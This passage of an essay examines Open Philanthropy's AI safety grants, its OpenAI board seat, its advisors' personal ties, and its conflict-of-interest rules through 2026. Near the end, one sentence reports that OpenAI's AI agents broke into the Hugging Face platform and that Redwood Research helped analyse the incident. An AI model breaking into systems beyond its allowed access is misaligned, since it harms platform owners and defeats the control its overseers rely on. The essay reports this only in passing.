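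The ranking has held up well, as OpenAI and DeepMind both became leading AI developers. The advisors' knowledge of the field was useful for that ranking, but whether the grant would make OpenAI safer was a separate question.

### Grants to university groups

The first large academic grant, in 2016, was $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* mentions discussions with Russell in its account of the process, but no review by the advisors. The advisors appear only in a forecast, which gave a 50% chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one relevant advisor would consider its reputation in the field reasonably good.

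The advisors had a more definite role in the four-year grant of $1,337,600 to Stanford in May 2017, for Percy Liang and three graduate students. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* records that two unnamed advisors reviewed Liang's proposal and recommended the grant to Dewey. They disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts of the proposal. Open Philanthropy left the research agenda open and let the discussion continue. At the end of the grant, it would decide on renewal using the advisors' evaluation of Liang's work, his next steps, and how well the program had brought students into the field.

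In July 2017 the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms received $2.4 million over four years, two-thirds of it for Yoshua Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal. The advisors spoke highly of Bengio's abilities, reputation and goals, but some had reservations about his research plan. Open Philanthropy (2017) was "not especially concerned," and expected the grant to be worthwhile even if he pursued exactly the projects he had proposed. In deciding whether to renew the grant, it would consider the advisors' assessment and the impressions of others in the field. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, which describes a grant of $1,450,016 to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan that October, doesn't mention advisors.

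The advisors' doubts about research plans therefore counted much less against Liang and Bengio than they had against MIRI in 2016. A plausible explanation is that Open Philanthropy was paying the professors partly to attract students and make AI safety a normal academic subject. Bengio's lab could do that even if some of its first projects were poor choices. Dewey had written that he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and AI risk, and that MIRI's research was much less useful for this.

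### Later decisions about MIRI

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI further support. The award totaled $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists much the same pros and cons as before, but this time a committee set the amount. Its members were staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the relevant organizations. Each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, and Open Philanthropy averaged their proposals.

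Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that involving more people should make decisions less idiosyncratic and give each grantee more "points of accountability." The committee was still "a small set of close-in people," and averaging let a member with an unusual opinion affect the result. Open Philanthropy admitted that it wasn't providing as much oversight and vetting as it wanted, and individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. The committee set a further grant of $7,703,750 in 2020. Open Philanthropy replaced the committee with two of its own teams in February 2022.

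In early 2017, months before the renewal, MIRI moved a large part of its effort to new research directions. By the end of 2020, Soares had reported in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* that these had "largely failed," in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep focusing mainly on them. This is little evidence of whether the reviewer was right about logical induction, because MIRI had continued its work on the foundations of agency separately. But it does show a weakness in using one result to justify general support, which the grantee can spend on something else. MIRI later turned toward policy and public outreach, which readers discussed in response to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

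### What the OpenAI board seat achieved

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped launch Anthropic, a rival AI company. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and left in November 2023, after the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then agreed to take him back. One critic argued that losing the seat destroyed all of the deal's value.

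Hoffman, another critic, had thought the price too high from the start. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he observed that $30 million was only about 3% of the money OpenAI eventually expected to have. He reasoned that if OpenAI didn't much need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety venture.

Others worried that the money sped up AI development. A defender on the funder's side, who had reread messages from the time and talked with Karnofsky, replied that OpenAI would almost certainly have started anyway. The defender argued that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised its next round of money and created its for-profit company sooner than 2019. A skeptic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of being a winner. With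 those invented numbers, $30 million gives a lab with no other money a 26% chance of at least one winner, while a lab that already has $1 billion is almost sure to draw one without the extra money. OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so the dispute is partly about how readily OpenAI could have drawn on that pledge. The defender also rejected the urn comparison, because investors respond to a good story and smaller milestones.

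There is less evidence about the benefits. The same defender said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but that any one director's influence is hard to establish. According to a secondhand account, an Open Philanthropy researcher said his board seat had led to positive changes she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements. Karnofsky later said OpenAI had done a number of good things and set some important precedents, while accepting that faster AI progress was bad, all else being equal. None of these accounts includes a specific decision that OpenAI would have made differently without him.

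In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, gave Christiano, one of the former advisors, a similar job by appointing him to its board and safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He thought outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." Little public evidence supports the 2017 partnership by that standard.

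## What was disclosed about personal ties, and the dispute over bias

At the bottom of its page on the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both technical advisors, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy and was joining OpenAI's board, was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Earlier on the same page, Open Philanthropy treated such ties as an advantage, expecting "informal relationships" between the two organizations to help them communicate. That was probably true, but friendships could also make it harder for Karnofsky to judge OpenAI impartially or to oppose his friends' colleagues once he was on the board.

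Open Philanthropy did not say whether anyone recused themselves from the decision because of a conflict of interest. It said it had discussed the grant with its technical advisors, but not whether these included the two who worked for OpenAI. It also didn't explain what part Karnofsky played in approving the grant, or name the grant investigator, the staff member who examines a possible grant and makes the case for or against it.

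### From public to internal disclosure

Open Philanthropy wrote in depth about most of its grants until September 2016, and after that it did so for only some. It included relationship disclosures in its public write-ups until August 2017, when it generally stopped and removed most of the old disclosures from its website.

Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives two reasons for removing most of the disclosures it had published. The organization had changed its mind about what was important to share, and some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant. Grant investigators still had to tell decision-makers about relevant relationships before anyone approved a grant. Open Philanthropy did not want to rule out grants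 to people its staff knew, because it thought doing so would mean missing some of its best opportunities.

The privacy concern is reasonable, since few people want a funder's website to list whom they live with. Internal disclosure can help colleagues catch an investigator who favors a friend. It works less well when the person with the tie runs the organization, as Karnofsky did, because he is disclosing it to colleagues, many of whom work for him.

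Open Philanthropy's surviving pages from early 2017 are inconsistent in disclosing ties to its advisors. That March, it gave $25,000 to a prize for clear explanations of machine learning, which Olah also helped fund. Its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning — General Support* names him as a funder but not as an advisor. The page on Liang's grant has no relationship disclosure either. Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, where Liang was a professor, but Open Philanthropy didn't name the two advisors who reviewed Liang's proposal, so readers can't tell whether Steinhardt was one of them. Open Philanthropy may have removed disclosures from these two pages or never written any. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), which praises a workshop that Steinhardt ran with money from the grant, still carries a note that he was an advisor.

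Outsiders could count the disclosures while they were public. On August 12, the GitHub user riceissa (2017) published a table marking which of Open Philanthropy's grants had one. In a query posted around the same time, riceissa totaled the disclosures, and the money involved, for each person on the funder's side. Outsiders can't make the same count for most later grants.

### The later conflict-of-interest rules

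By 2025 Open Philanthropy had published a summary of a more detailed policy. Each grant investigator keeps a list of family members, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team consults the organization's leaders and decides which conflicts need action. The investigator may only have to tell the people who approve the grant, or may need an independent reviewer or have to withdraw from the investigation.

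Recusal is not automatic. It depends on how strong the conflict is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether reasonable alternative reviewers are available. The availability of other reviewers could matter a great deal in a small field. Open Philanthropy relied on its advisors in 2016 largely because it thought few other people could do the job, and it could keep someone with a conflict involved in a decision for the same reason.

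One of the policy's examples of a conflict is a staff member supervising the investigation of a grant to a friend. These rules would probably have required Karnofsky to list his ties to OpenAI, but would not necessarily have excluded him from the decision.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, as posted online in 2026, keeps the same range of remedies and adds a section on nonprofit boards. It generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with their job at the funder. It suggests that staff attend board meetings as observers or give detailed feedback instead. Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving's predecessor, had made a board seat central to its partnership with OpenAI.

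Both versions apply to "team members," and neither mentions outside technical advisors. The newer one covers anyone "investigating or recommending grants," which might include an advisor, but Coefficient Giving doesn't say whether it does. An advisor's opinion can largely decide a grant. According to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*, Open Philanthropy gave Leap Labs $230,000 mainly because an external technical advisor, whom it did not name, recommended the grant.

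The Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, considered a rule that relied more on public disclosure. Under its draft policy, *Request for Feedback*, a fund member could stay involved in a grant decision even if a very close friend or partner worked for the potential grantee or received money from it. If the member stayed involved and the grant went ahead, the fund should disclose the tie publicly. An ordinary friendship would require neither withdrawal nor disclosure unless the two people lived together. Open Philanthropy's handling of the OpenAI grant in March 2017 would roughly have met this standard, but by the end of August its own policy no longer required such disclosure.

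### What the advisors' connections were good for

The best evidence that close advisors were useful comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition. Amodei joined the review panel and argued that 11 proposals should advance to the second round. Ten did, and Open Philanthropy believed, though it wasn't certain, that they would not have advanced without him. Four of the ten received grants.

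Dewey and Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's main contact for the competition, both thought Amodei's presence was probably a net benefit. They pointed to the four funded projects but didn't give the success rate of the other second-round proposals, and without it the four projects aren't much evidence. They also weren't confident about how much good the four projects would do. Dewey had helped the institute run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, so he was partly assessing his own work.

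The same update contains a smaller but more convincing example. The advisors learned that some applicants were confused about the rules on overhead costs, or worried about who was on the panel and about a decision to make smaller grants to more projects. Lempel passed this on to the institute, and Open Philanthropy thought the resulting changes in communication were likely valuable. Applicants may hesitate to complain to people deciding whether to fund them, so a funder is more likely to hear what they think if it has friends in the field.

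Advisors also saved Open Philanthropy time, which it was short of. Lempel thought its involvement in the competition had been worth the money, but was less sure it had been worth the substantial time he spent on it. The shortage lasted for years, and for a while even after November 2022, only one person there focused mainly on funding technical safety research. Someone in that position can make more grants with the help of trusted experts, but has few colleagues who can tell when the experts are wrong.

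### The charge of a shared blind spot

In 2017 a commenter who had looked into the MIRI and OpenAI grants noticed that all four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favored an approach to AI safety based on it. Open Philanthropy had asked them to judge MIRI, which worked in a different tradition, but did not seem to have asked anyone from that tradition to judge OpenAI, where two of the four advisors worked. The commenter thought this looked bad for a funder trying to avoid blind spots.

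Another commenter was critical of deep learning but thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea. The commenter couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and then moved toward machine learning. Open Philanthropy also consulted MIRI's staff regularly, though the commenter didn't know whether it had consulted them about OpenAI. Both commenters agreed that the public explanation of the grant reflected poorly on Open Philanthropy.

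The first commenter listed in reply several contributors to an online forum on Agent Foundations, including Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski and Vadim Kosoy. Some of them would have been awkward choices for the MIRI review, since Kosoy had written one of the five submissions and Demski later joined MIRI. But those objections don't apply to the OpenAI grant, where a skeptic of the industry labs would have been most useful.

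The advisors' shared interest in machine learning has proved less of a handicap than their critics feared. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, so the advisors who took deep learning seriously were right to do so. But they could still have been too trusting of the labs where their friends worked.

Rivalry is harder to find in the record. Christiano, whose approach Dewey preferred to MIRI's, was the advisor most optimistic about MIRI. A critic who suspected the advisors of simply marking down a competitor to their own research programs would have expected the opposite.

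The advisors also didn't all think alike, as their disagreements over Liang's proposal show. Open Philanthropy went against the balance of their advice when it increased MIRI's funding in 2017. The outside academics were also unimpressed by most of the MIRI papers, so the low opinion of those papers was not just a prejudice within Karnofsky's circle.

However, the academics had not assessed relevance to AI risk, the question on which a shared assumption among the advisors would have done the most damage. The internal reviewers doubted that the problem addressed in the theorem-prover paper would ever matter. They may well have been right, but Open Philanthropy had no outside opinion on this to compare with theirs.

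One critic of the OpenAI grant complained that nothing in the published account suggested that Karnofsky or the two advisors at OpenAI had stayed out of the decision. The critic did not accuse them of acting improperly, but thought funders should avoid even the appearance of it, so that nobody has to work out how suspicious each grant is. Someone else asked whether, in hindsight, anyone thought anything was wrong with the grant.

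A harsher critic later wanted objective third parties to re-examine potentially every major decision involving Karnofsky and Christiano. Another commenter asked who these completely objective people would be, and why objectivity should count for more than good judgment or having predicted the problem at the time. This reply is close to Karnofsky's original reason for trusting people he knew. It is a decent argument for keeping such people involved but a poor one for letting them decide alone, because a funder can ask a friend for advice and still get a second opinion from someone who has nothing to gain.

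### The ties to Anthropic

The connections became much more valuable after the grant. Both Amodeis rose to vice-president-level jobs at OpenAI, then left and helped found Anthropic, a leading AI company, in 2021. Olah was also a co-founder, so two of the four advisors were now founders of the company. Wikipedia's *Chris Olah* cites a 2025 Forbes report that Olah's stake had made him a billionaire.

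Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving have given away. When one commenter raised this as a possible conflict of interest, another called that a big stretch, since the investment hadn't gone through Open Philanthropy. That is a fair point about Open Philanthropy's grant rules, but the investment still gave the largest funder of AI safety work a financial interest in one of the companies whose AI that work is meant to keep safe.

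Christiano had a role at Anthropic too, as one of the first five trustees, in 2023, of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. A critic pointed out that all five had connections to Open Philanthropy or GiveWell. Two had worked at one of the two, and two had led organizations that Open Philanthropy funded. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy for years and was married to Ajeya Cotra, who led its AI funding.

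Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. He has said publicly that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI, but has declined to give the amounts. He did not deny that the conflict of interest might be affecting his views, but he objected when people inferred from his marriage that he must agree with Anthropic on a particular issue.

Carlsmith was another senior figure to move to Anthropic that November. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described his new job as helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He had led the team that investigated Open Philanthropy's main beliefs about AI, including when transformative AI might arrive. Karnofsky had once relied on Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt on that question.

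Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a New York Times article published on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, and reproduced in part in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check who now benefits from the shares. Moskovitz, who had also been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, told the newspaper that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. His statement is some evidence that the investment hasn't made him favor the company.

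### Advisors and donors since 2025

Open Philanthropy continued to use technical advisors. It consulted them when drawing up a list of 21 research areas for a 2025 call for research proposals, which had a budget of about $40 million over five months. The *Request for Proposals* does not name the advisors, but it says the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not an objective ranking.

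An open call reaches people the advisors don't know. Anyone could apply with a 300-word expression of interest, whereas Open Philanthropy had asked Liang for his proposal in 2017. But applicants in three areas faced a high bar. Two of these, probably the closest to MIRI's old work, were conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new ways to make superintelligent systems safe. Open Philanthropy also wrote that making such systems safe seemed to require fundamental research, so it wasn't dismissing theory in general.

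In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger defended the organization's early bets on AI, which he thought had "aged really well." One of them was Redwood Research, a safety organization that Coefficient Giving helped start and gave $36 million in November 2025. The following summer, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyze how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Berger said this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy, and that companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves.

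When Smith raised the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation," Berger answered that it was "definitely not." He didn't think it had the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as others did. That may be true of the current staff, but Smith also described the organization as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to be one of the two main channels for donations from newly rich AI employees and founders.

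Berger had estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) warned that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on how highly investors valued those companies. If a safety group funded by Coefficient Giving found a serious flaw in Anthropic's models, publishing it could reduce the value of the shares that pay for later grants.

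Anthropic's listing has made this more pressing. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists Coefficient Giving among the organizations that could receive significant funds from the company's staff. Amodei and Olah, who once advised the funder on other people's grants, could become donors to it. Coefficient Giving's public conflict-of-interest summary requires staff to disclose any gift worth more than $50 from a grantee, but doesn't mention donors whose companies its grantees might investigate.
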